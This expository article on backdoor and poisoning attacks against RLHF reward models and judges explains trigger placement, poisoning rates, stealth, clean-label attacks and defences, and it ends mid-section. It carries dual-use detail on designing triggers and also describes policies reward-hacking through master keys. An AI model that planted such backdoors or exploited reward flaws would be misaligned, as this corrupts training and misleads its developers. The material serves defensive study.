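# Backdoored Reward Models: Poisoned Comparisons, Secret Triggers and the Policies Trained on Them

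## Reward models, preference comparisons and backdoors

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from human judgements, usually comparisons in which a person has picked the better of two answers. Someone who can tamper with those comparisons can therefore influence what the policy learns without modifying the policy directly.

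A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. A backdoored reward model scores ordinary answers much as a clean one would, but gives higher scores to the attacker's preferred answers when the trigger is present. Researchers studied backdoors in text classifiers before they turned to reward models. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack in which poisoned data made a sentiment classifier rate a text as positive if it mentioned James Bond.

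### From human feedback to a trained policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides into four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning. A language model that has only been pre-trained handles conversation badly, so developers train it further on example conversations. It then answers in the right format, but the answers aren't reliably good.

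Next, developers collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses one by a criterion such as harmlessness. Each comparison contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In the public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Such data is expensive, and many developers reuse what others have published. Baumgärtner and colleagues used about 44,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset and 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, whose makers inferred preferences from votes on Reddit posts.

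The third stage produces the reward model, which is commonly the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number. In the last stage, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. No human looks at these answers. The scores come from a model trained on the annotators' comparisons, including any dishonest ones.

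### The Bradley–Terry loss

People give choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator made:

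loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73%. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the other answer, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, the loss is 1.31.

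The size of the correction also depends on the label. At a gap of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the reversed one, so the wrong label changes the scores almost three times as much. At a gap of 3, it changes them about twenty times as much. A false label on an easy pair therefore has a large effect in a single training step, although many correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it.

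The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so raising both by 10 leaves the probability at 73%. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and the loss does not constrain any amount that a prompt adds to the scores of both its answers.

### What the policy maximises

A policy that chased the score alone would soon drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The policy maximises, on average over prompts and its own answers,

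r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Rando and Tramèr optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a term that preserves skills from pre-training. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler method called best-of-N. For each prompt they sampled 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers and repeated the cycle three times.

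The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

optimal policy(y | x) = starting model(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Take β = 0.5 and an answer that scores 2 points above all the alternatives. Its odds grow by a factor of e^4, about 55. An answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time would come up about 36% of the time. One that it gave once in a million tries would still be very rare, at about 55 in a million. A bonus in the reward can thus change behaviour a great deal, but at a given β the outcome depends on what the starting model was already disposed to write.

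Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a change of variables to write the preference loss as a function of the policy itself. Solving the equation above for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers' rewards. Minimizing the resulting loss raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without sampling or reinforcement learning. Comparisons that an attacker has written, altered or mislabelled (poisoned comparisons) then affect the policy with no reward model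 in between.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers use two measures to evaluate a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of comparisons without the trigger that the reward model ranks correctly. The attacker wants this to stay unchanged so that a developer who tests the model on ordinary held-out comparisons will notice nothing. Attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the result the attacker wants.

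Rando and Tramèr's attack puts the word "SUDO" at the end of a prompt. They want the reward model to score the harmless answer above the harmful one without this trigger and below it with the trigger. To test this, they add the word to every test prompt and check how far the reward model's accuracy falls. In other studies, an attack succeeds when a policy writes a certain kind of text, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

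An attack's success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned preference data to make the reward model favour answers that praise or criticise a chosen company or group. Reward models trained on the clean Anthropic data ranked such answers above the originally preferred ones 22% of the time, and poisoning raised this to 88% on average. On the Reddit data the rate rose from 65% to 90%, a much smaller change. Clean accuracy hardly moved, staying near 72% on one dataset and 73% on the other.

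A model can rank the attacker's answer first but seldom write anything like it, so it also matters whether one measures rankings or behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. The two trained models, one Pythia and one Qwen, both gave the attacker's answer the higher probability on nearly all the poisoned training comparisons. On held-out prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

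### Noise, adversarial inputs and accidents

Preference data contains many accidental errors even when nobody has poisoned it. Annotators disagree with one another, and in Rando and Tramèr's experiments a clean reward model agreed with the human label on only 73% of test comparisons, which they describe as very strong performance for that dataset.

The effect of wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons are mislabeled. If the errors fall at random, about 99% of the labels on any kind of text are still correct, and the errors largely average out. If all 100 fall on prompts containing an odd word that appears nowhere else, every label involving that word is wrong. The reward model can then fit both the 9,900 correct labels and the 100 false ones by learning to reverse its preferences when the word appears, which lowers its training loss. *Efficient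 Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes random corruption, which most earlier work on noisy preferences assumed, from corruption by an adversary who selects which comparisons to alter.

Adversarial inputs differ from backdoors in when the attacker acts. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a finished model to ignore its safety training. People find jailbreaks by trial and error or by automated search, exploiting weaknesses that the developers left by mistake. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance and teaches the model to respond to it during training. A simple way to tell the two apart is to try the trigger on a model trained on clean data. When Rando and Tramèr did this, their trigger word had no effect.

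Ordinary training can also produce something close to a trigger by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's staff found that one reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, scored answers with the creature words higher than other answers to the same problem in 76% of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew in samples without the personality prompt, although the reward applied only with it. No attacker was involved, and users noticed the goblins because they appeared openly. Still, the case is direct evidence from a commercial system that a reward signal that arbitrarily favors a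 word can change a policy, and that the change may spread beyond the condition that produced it.

### Who could plant one

Annotators have the most obvious opportunity to poison comparisons. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, a malicious annotator writes harmful prompts that contain the trigger, then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The annotator cannot write the answers or intervene later, when the reward model scores the policy's own text. The scenario assumes that nobody checks the labels. Paid annotation is still used, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through data work platforms, who help with "preference selection". Rando and Tramèr add that the risk may grow if developers automatically take in feedback from millions of chatbot users, whom they have no reason to trust.

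Contributors to a public dataset can do more, because they may also write the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model produce answers that closely resembled the originals apart from the favourable or unfavourable mention, which made them hard to filter out. They suggest marketing departments as plausible attackers. Their attacker adds comparisons but cannot control how developers use them. A more restricted attacker can only flip labels in an existing dataset. Some developers do train on public preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists among its preference data the public HelpSteer3 collection and part of a public set of 140,000 human preferences from a site where visitors vote between chatbots.

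NVIDIA's team built the same reward model on the weights of Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Nothing suggests that these contain a backdoor, and building on them is normal practice. But a supplier of weights controls every step before release, and a customer who downloads them has no record of the comparisons used in training.

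Finally, the operator of a training platform, who receives a customer's data and returns a finished model, could alter the comparisons, change the loss or edit the weights after training. The customer's own copy of the data would still look clean.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Where a program can check an answer, as with much mathematics and code, laboratories now use the check as the reward instead of a learned reward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pipelines of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards. Most of OLMo 3's preferences do not come from humans. For 125,000 of its comparisons, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected ones.

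Learned scorers are still common for open-ended tasks, but their form has changed. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative one that follows written rubrics and reasons in text before giving a verdict. The policy network itself serves as this reward model. DeepSeek says that a small set of human annotations is enough. Most of the attack results above come from the older kind of reward model, so the same numbers may not hold for the newer kind.

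NVIDIA has taken a similar approach but keeps the reward model separate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, and that reasoning reward models reduce the problem but leave "substantial failure cases". NVIDIA therefore built the reward model on its largest model. The reward model compares two answers, scores each, and can apply principles that the developers supply.

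Its successor is used in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). During reinforcement learning, each sample goes either to a program that verifies it or to a reward model. For some mathematics and science questions, NVIDIA used a language model, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Flash, as a judge to grade the answers. A specialised "alignment teacher" learns mainly from the generative reward model, and its training also includes newly collected preference data. The Super model then learns from that teacher by distillation, training on its own answers to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to them. The reward model's preferences therefore reach the released model through the alignment teacher, which supervises 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

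## Three views of how serious the threat is

Researchers agree that a backdoor can be planted in a reward model but disagree about how much harm it would do. Some stress that an attacker needs little poisoned data and that the resulting model looks normal. Others point out that the attack often fades during the later stages of training, or doubt that an attacker could reach the data. More recent work treats planted triggers as one instance of a broader problem, since reward models respond to meaningless cues even when nobody has tampered with them.

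### Corruption is cheap and hard to see

The first argument for alarm is that the attacker needs very little. Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model then scored the harmful answer above the harmless one more than half the time when the trigger was present. The attack took little skill, since comparisons picked at random worked about as well as those chosen with the help of a clean reward model. Every trigger string they tried was effective, including a single dollar sign, and the larger of their two models was no safer than the smaller.

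A developer would also struggle to notice the poisoning, because the reward model's accuracy on clean data did not change. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't help, because developers collect such prompts on purpose to teach the model what to avoid. Searching for wrong labels would also be difficult. Even a clean reward model often disagrees with honest labels, so a filter that flagged every disagreement would flag far more honest comparisons than poisoned ones.

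Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models that act as judges in *BadJudge*. In their scenario, the attacker poisons the judge's training data and also owns one of the models being judged. That model puts the trigger into all its answers, and the judge gives it top marks. They found that a similarly small share of poisoned data was enough. They argue that attackers have several ways to compromise a judge, since developers of open judges gather data from the web and volunteers, and users download finished weights from strangers.

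The evidence on judges is weaker in two respects. The attack that needed the least poisoned data assumed an attacker who could choose which training examples to alter, which an ordinary annotator cannot do. In several of the other settings, clean accuracy (the judge's agreement with a reference judge) fell noticeably, so a careful developer might have seen that something was wrong.

### The full pipeline resists

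A poisoned reward model causes harm mainly through the policy trained on it, and the policy is harder to backdoor than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons before the trained policy misbehaved when the trigger appeared. They called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and said that such a rate "might be impractical" outside the laboratory.

They offer two explanations. First, human annotators disagree so often that a training method has to tolerate many wrong labels to work, and this tolerance may also reduce the effect of deliberately wrong ones. Second, the attacker can't control which answers the policy writes during reinforcement learning. If the policy never writes a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, it never receives the backdoor's reward.

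The experiment also favored the attacker by assuming that the developer reused the annotators' prompts, trigger included, during reinforcement learning. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would not appear in the policy's training. On the other hand, Rando and Tramèr worked with an existing dataset and could not design prompts for the particular model under attack, as a determined attacker might.

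This view has some theoretical support. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues showed that an attacker may need to add many comparisons to a dataset to mislead training.

A separate doubt is whether attackers could get access to the training data. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, planted backdoors in reward models and succeeded most of the time. But they concluded that the attack's "feasibility in real-world RM scenarios remains questionable", because most institutions select and guard their data carefully. They give no evidence for that claim, and it is more plausible for some data sources than for others. A laboratory may vet its own annotators well and still train on public preference data, as NVIDIA does. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work showing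 that attackers can change what later users of a published dataset download by buying expired web domains that the dataset still links to.

Rando and Tramèr's paper is the main evidence for both alarm and reassurance. They summarize it by saying that poisoning the reward model "requires very little data" and that RLHF "might be inherently robust" to small amounts of poisoned annotations. These statements are compatible because they describe different stages of training. Which matters more depends on how people use the reward model. When a developer uses a judge to rank products on a leaderboard, or a safety classifier to block dangerous prompts, the corrupted model makes the decision directly, with no later training stage that might weaken the attack.

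Some researchers who have since tested the whole pipeline think the reassurance is misplaced. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, also found that poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect on the policy. But when they poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data as well, the backdoor appeared in all but their smallest model. Testing one stage at a time can therefore make an attack look harmless, which they call the "single-attacker illusion", and they conclude that analyzing the security of each stage separately is unreliable. Their attack requires someone to corrupt two datasets with the same trigger. When they gave each dataset a different trigger, as two uncoordinated attackers would, the effect in the reward-model pipeline nearly vanished.

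Replacing learned rewards with verifiable ones would prevent attacks through the reward model, but not all backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can also plant a backdoor during that kind of training.

### Planted triggers belong to a wider weakness

A third group of studies questions whether backdoors deserve a category of their own. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines an unstable preference as one that reverses after an edit that should make no difference. Let x be a prompt, with a better answer and a worse one, and let x′, better′ and worse′ be the same three texts after the edit. People still prefer the better answer, and the reward model at first agrees, but then

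r(x, better) > r(x, worse) and r(x′, better′) < r(x′, worse′).

This definition covers adding a trigger word to the prompt of a backdoored model, rewording the answers an unpoisoned model scores, and appending a warning to the good answer and a reassurance to the bad one. The study therefore describes a backdoor trigger as "an extreme case of preference instability". It attributes all three failures to features that predict the preferred answer in the training data but stop predicting it when the wording changes. An attacker who poisons comparisons adds another such feature, and the Bradley–Terry loss encourages the model to use it, as it does with accidental features.

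Several findings on unpoisoned models support this view. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often accept an empty phrase such as "Thought process:", or a lone colon, as a correct answer, and called these inputs master keys. *HARVE* (2026) reports severe failures among open reward models on certain superficial cues, a class that includes length and polish. Shen and colleagues gave reward models pairs of similar questions and found that the models matched answers to questions little better than chance. The same models did well on ordinary test comparisons, so standard testing had missed this weakness, as it misses a backdoor.

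In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for text that a leading reward model would overrate. In one version of the attack, all 800 of the resulting gibberish strings outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored very low, so an attacker has to search for the strings that work. The search also ran without the usual KL penalty, so an ordinary training run would be much less likely to produce such strings.

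This view can make poisoning look less important, because an attacker has little reason to bribe an annotator if a colon can fool a judge. It can also make poisoning look more important. If reward models pick up arbitrary cues this easily, it is unsurprising that a few poisoned comparisons can add another.

Planted and accidental cues still differ in practice. Anyone can discover a master key, and once it is known, developers can train against it. Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated the problem in their judges by adding training examples of empty openings labelled as wrong. Some proprietary models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4, were already far less susceptible than the open models tested. But only the attacker knows a planted trigger, so a developer cannot write counterexamples to it. The comparison with accidental cues is therefore more convincing as an explanation of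 how backdoors arise than as a guide to defending against them.

### Questions that divide the views

The seriousness of the threat depends largely on whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned comparisons or a certain share of the dataset. Suppose that 500 poisoned comparisons are enough to corrupt a reward model trained on 100,000. If the share matters, an attacker would need 50,000 in a dataset of 10 million, far more than one annotator is likely to write. If the number matters, 500 would still be enough, and a larger dataset would offer no protection. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoning rate within a single dataset, so the number and the share rose together, and their reward-model results don't show which one matters.

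A backdoor's strength may depend on the number of poisoned comparisons or on their share of the dataset, and there is an argument for each. Clean comparisons do not contain a rare trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples that contradict the poisoned ones. This suggests that the number matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues reached that conclusion for pre-training, which is a different kind of training. For the policy, Rando and Tramèr lean towards the share. They doubled the number of passes over a less heavily poisoned dataset, and the backdoor was still weaker than one planted at a higher rate. If they are right, the small sets of human annotations that DeepSeek now considers sufficient carry a risk, since each annotator contributes a larger share of the data.

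The threat also depends on how broadly the model learns the trigger. It may respond only to the exact string the attacker planted, or to anything similar, such as any odd word at the end of a prompt. A narrow trigger is hard to find by accident, while a broad one will sometimes fire on innocent text (false activation). If that happened once in 10,000 answers, a training run that scored 10 million would contain about 1,000 wrongly inflated or reversed scores. These errors could expose the backdoor or spread the attacker's preference to people who never used the trigger. A very broad trigger would also be hard to tell from the accidental cues that unpoisoned models follow.

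It would matter much less that reward models are easy to corrupt if developers could routinely remove backdoors. Tong and colleagues report that weight averaging, which combines models by averaging their parameters, eliminated the backdoor in their judges, and developers can use it without knowing the trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a method that suppresses the internal features a trigger activates, but finding those features requires examples that contain the trigger. The method restored most of the judgements that the trigger had reversed but far fewer of those reversed by rewording. This suggests that one repair may not work equally well for planted and accidental cues.

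It is also hard to tell whether a backdoor is gone or only dormant. Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, since the backdoor appears when the comparisons are poisoned too. But one of their own experiments suggests otherwise, because a poisoned reward model could not restore the earlier backdoor after a clean round of DPO.

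The alarmed and reassuring views differ most directly on whether the backdoor passes from the reward model to the policy, and the published results conflict. Rando and Tramèr included poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, and state that their attack also works when that data is clean. Sanderson and colleagues found that the attack failed without poisoned fine-tuning data, even at a poisoning rate that was enough for Rando and Tramèr. The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* showed a similar gap between what a model ranks first and what it writes.

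A policy can learn to exploit accidental cues in its reward model without any attacker. Zhao and colleagues came across master keys when a training run collapsed and the policy began answering questions with little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:". The policy could write those phrases itself and collect the reward immediately. It could not do the same with a trigger word that only a user can put in the prompt.

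## Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the response

A reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, and an attacker can put the trigger in either one. A prompt-side trigger is present when the model scores each answer in a comparison, whereas a response-side trigger appears in only one of them. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the trigger's position determines what the model has to learn.

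### A bonus for one answer

Write the reward as a quality term plus a trigger term:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + trigger term,

where q is the score that a clean model would give. For a response-side trigger, the trigger term can be a constant b that the model adds whenever the answer contains the trigger.

Suppose a good answer has quality 1.2 and a poor one has quality 0.2, and an attacker puts the trigger in the poor answer and labels it as preferred. While b, the amount the trigger adds to the score, is still 0, the model assigns that label a probability of 27%. At b = 1 the two answers have equal scores. At b = 3 the poor answer scores 3.2 against 1.2, and the probability of the attacker's label is 88%.

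Every poisoned comparison of this kind raises b, because a larger b lowers the loss. If the trigger occurs nowhere else in the data, no other comparison lowers b, so it keeps growing until training stops. Its growth slows because the slope of the loss falls from 0.73 at b = 0 to 0.12 at b = 3.

The bonus b does not depend on what else the answer says. An answer with the trigger beats any answer without it whose quality advantage is smaller than b, so if b is large enough, an answer with the trigger always beats one without it. If both answers carry the trigger, the bonuses cancel.

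### Why a bonus in the prompt cancels

A trigger in the prompt always produces that cancellation. With the same two answers, the scores become 1.2 + b and 0.2 + b, so the gap is 1 and the model gives the good answer a 73% chance, whatever b is. The loss therefore doesn't depend on b, and training on poisoned comparisons doesn't change b. Such a bonus wouldn't help the attacker anyway, because it would raise the reward of every answer to the prompt equally, and the constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy would absorb it.

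The model therefore needs a term that treats the two answers differently when the trigger is present. Let h(y) be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let T be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Then

r(x, y) = (w + c·T) · h(y) + b·T.

Here w is the value of harmlessness on ordinary prompts, and c is the change that the trigger makes to it. Statisticians call c·T·h(y) an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose w = 2, and the attacker labels the harmful answer as preferred whenever the trigger is present:

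| c | Harmless answer's lead with the trigger | Predicted chance of the attacker's label | Loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −4 | −2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Until c falls below −2, the trigger only weakens the preference for harmless answers. Below −2, the trigger reverses that preference, and the model gives harmless answers lower scores. The poisoned comparisons also push w down, but the far more numerous clean comparisons push it back up. The clean comparisons don't affect c, because T is 0 in all of them. The model can therefore learn the reversal and still prefer harmless answers when the trigger is absent.

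A model that scored the prompt and the answer separately and added the results could not learn this. Real reward models read the two as one text, which they must do because the same answer, such as "yes", can be good for one question and bad for another. They do not always relate the answer to the prompt well, as the near-chance results in Shen and colleagues' matching test showed.

The cancellation also depends on the loss. A judge that scores responses from 1 to 5 has a fixed scale, so a trigger in the prompt can raise the score directly. Tong and colleagues planted working triggers in the instruction given to a judge.

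### Signs of a reversal in a real model

Rando and Tramèr put their trigger in the prompt, and their measurements can test this account. For each pair of test answers, they plotted the harmless answer's lead with the trigger against its lead without it. In the poisoned models the two leads were negatively correlated, more strongly at higher poisoning rates. The pairs with the largest leads without the trigger tended to shift furthest towards the harmful answer when it was added, as expected if the trigger changes the sign of the lead. A fixed bonus for harmful answers would instead have reduced every lead by the same amount and preserved their order.

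Accuracy with the trigger levelled off at almost exactly 27%, which also fits a reversal of the model's judgements. A clean model agreed with 73% of the human labels, so reversing all its judgements would leave 27% agreement. A response-side trigger is not limited to a 73% success rate, because its bonus can outweigh any difference in quality. An attack success rate of 73% could therefore mean a complete reversal for a prompt-side trigger but a rather weak bonus for a response-side one.

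A prompt-side trigger may also be harder to detect from the model's internal states. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* compared the two positions using Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect edits that had reversed the model's preference, based on the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers. On the Anthropic data, the paper reports 74% accuracy when the edit added a phrase to each answer, but only 54% when it added the trigger word to the prompt. On a second dataset, of factual questions, the figures were 97% and 89%. Both kinds of edit became easy to detect once the states were passed through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large set of mostly inactive features. The phrases were whole sentences and the trigger was one word, so the edits differed in length as well as position.

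### "GOOD!" in front of an answer

The clearest published example of a response-side backdoor is in an appendix to Shen and colleagues' paper. They used four datasets of human preferences, on answering questions, translating, summarising and paraphrasing tweets. In each training set, they altered 1% of the data by putting a trigger in front of an answer and changing its label to preferred. The triggers were the word "GOOD!" and the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!". They then trained reward models from GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion.

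To measure success, they took test answers that people had not preferred, added the trigger, and counted how often the reward model now classed them as preferred. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Trigger | Reward model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Word | GPT-2 | 86.2% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Word | LLaMA-7B | 85.5% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
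| Sentence | GPT-2 | 89.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Sentence | LLaMA-7B | 88.4% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The larger model was no safer, and clean accuracy fell by about two points at most. The last row probably makes the attack look slightly stealthier than it was, because it includes a clean accuracy of 88.7% on the Twitter data. That is five points above the unpoisoned model's and may be a misprint. On the other three datasets, the poisoned model in that row lost just under two points of clean accuracy.

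Shen and colleagues give no success rate for unpoisoned models, but it would not have been zero. A model with 75% clean accuracy already scores the wrong answer higher in a quarter of pairs, and some clean models may give a higher score to an answer that opens with a compliment. Even so, a rise from about 25% to almost 90% is large when only 1% of the data is poisoned. In terms of the formula, the learned bonus exceeded the difference in quality in nearly nine pairs out of ten.

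At the same poisoning rate, Rando and Tramèr's prompt-side trigger reversed the intended ranking in 58% of pairs. This is consistent with an interaction being harder to learn than a bonus, but the datasets and models differed, and the ceiling on a reversal accounts for part of the gap. A fair test would compare the same string in each position, using the same data.

### Rare strings, common words, styles and topics

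A rare string makes the most reliable trigger because clean data contains few or no examples to counteract the poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker puts a word in the preferred answer of 100 comparisons between equally good answers. If the word occurs nowhere else, nothing limits the bonus. Now suppose the word also occurs in one answer in each of 900 clean comparisons, and people preferred that answer half the time. Answers with the word then win 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and the best-fitting bonus is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. This gives an answer with the word a 55% chance of beating an equally good answer without it. "GOOD!" contains a common word but is still a rare string, because few clean answers open with it in capitals.

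The wording of a rare string seems to matter little, since every string Rando and Tramèr tried worked. But rare strings look odd, which is a weakness. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text poorly. Rando and Tramèr's trigger word raised perplexity by 59%, while the triggers in *GREAT*, which were angry remarks in ordinary English, raised it by 2.7%.

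Triggers based on style or sentence structure are harder to spot than rare words, but they can disturb the model's other judgements. Tong and colleagues compared all three kinds of trigger in answers that a judge scores from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of the judge's training data, first choosing items at random and then only from those that did not already have the top score. Before poisoning, the judge's clean accuracy was 42.5%, and it gave the top score to at most 14% of the answers with triggers.

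| Trigger | Top marks, random items | Clean accuracy, random items | Top marks, chosen items | Clean accuracy, chosen items |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Rare word | 25.0% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Style | 85.0% | 23.8% | 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Syntax | 10.0% | 43.8% | 87.5% | 25.0% |

Tong and colleagues call the rare word the strongest trigger. That holds when the attacker can choose the items, but with random items the style trigger did much better, though it nearly halved clean accuracy. They suggest that a syntactic trigger interferes with what the judge learns from other sentence structures. They tested only 80 answers in each setting, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between 25% and 85% is far too large for that.

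An emotional tone has no fixed wording, so the attacker has to teach it through examples. Dutta and colleagues wanted a model to help with violent requests when the user sounded angry. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry remarks for training and 560 for testing. They converted the training remarks to vectors, grouped similar ones and took the most central remark from each group. They appended these remarks to violent prompts and swapped the preference labels.

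Most of their experiments trained the policy directly with DPO. With 10% of the data poisoned, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 86% of violent requests that came with angry remarks it had never seen. The figure was 66% when they used a single angry remark instead of 2,000, and 51% for a model poisoned with Rando and Tramèr's word. With 1% poisoning, however, 100 remarks worked best, because a larger set repeated each remark too few times. All these Llama models also gave harmful answers to between 23% and 28% of normal prompts without the trigger. A pipeline with a separate reward model gave somewhat lower success rates.

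A trigger can also be a topic, which requires no added text. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences for that topic. This attack suits someone who can change labels but cannot write prompts or answers. It requires many more changes than a rare-string trigger does, because the data already contains honest comparisons on the topic. If the honest labels all agree and the attacker flips 30% of them, the model that fits best still gives the better answer a 70% chance of being preferred. The ranking reverses only when the attacker flips more than half.

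Some topic triggers are actually response-side triggers. In the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the topic was AI, and the rejected answers conveyed similar information to the preferred ones but without the negative stance. A model could fit those comparisons by favoring criticism of AI wherever it appears, without learning any interaction between prompt and response, because such criticism is rare in responses about other topics.

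### Poisoning without a wrong label

Most of these attacks leave plainly wrong labels that a careful reader of the data could find. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead alters the content of a comparison so that an honest annotator will choose the label the attacker wants.

The simplest version for text adds the trigger only to answers that are already good. Tong and colleagues tried this with training answers that had the top mark, and it barely worked. With a rare word as the trigger, the average mark rose from 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5, but only one answer in 80 received the top mark. With the style and syntax triggers, the average mark fell slightly.

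The Bradley–Terry loss suggests a reason, although Tong and colleagues' judge learned from written verdicts with a different loss. When quality already explains the label, the model has little left to learn from the trigger. If the answer with the trigger is better by 3 points, the model already gives the label a 95% chance, and the comparison pushes b up with a slope of only 0.05. If the trigger were on an answer 3 points worse and the label were false, the slope would be 0.95.

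Attackers can also backdoor the reward models that developers use to train image generators. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) developed a clean-label attack of this kind, called BadReward, in *The Alignment Illusion*. The triggers are everyday words in the prompt, each paired with a concept that the attacker wants in the picture. For example, "fruit" should produce strawberries, "CEO" a bald person and "traffic accident" blood.

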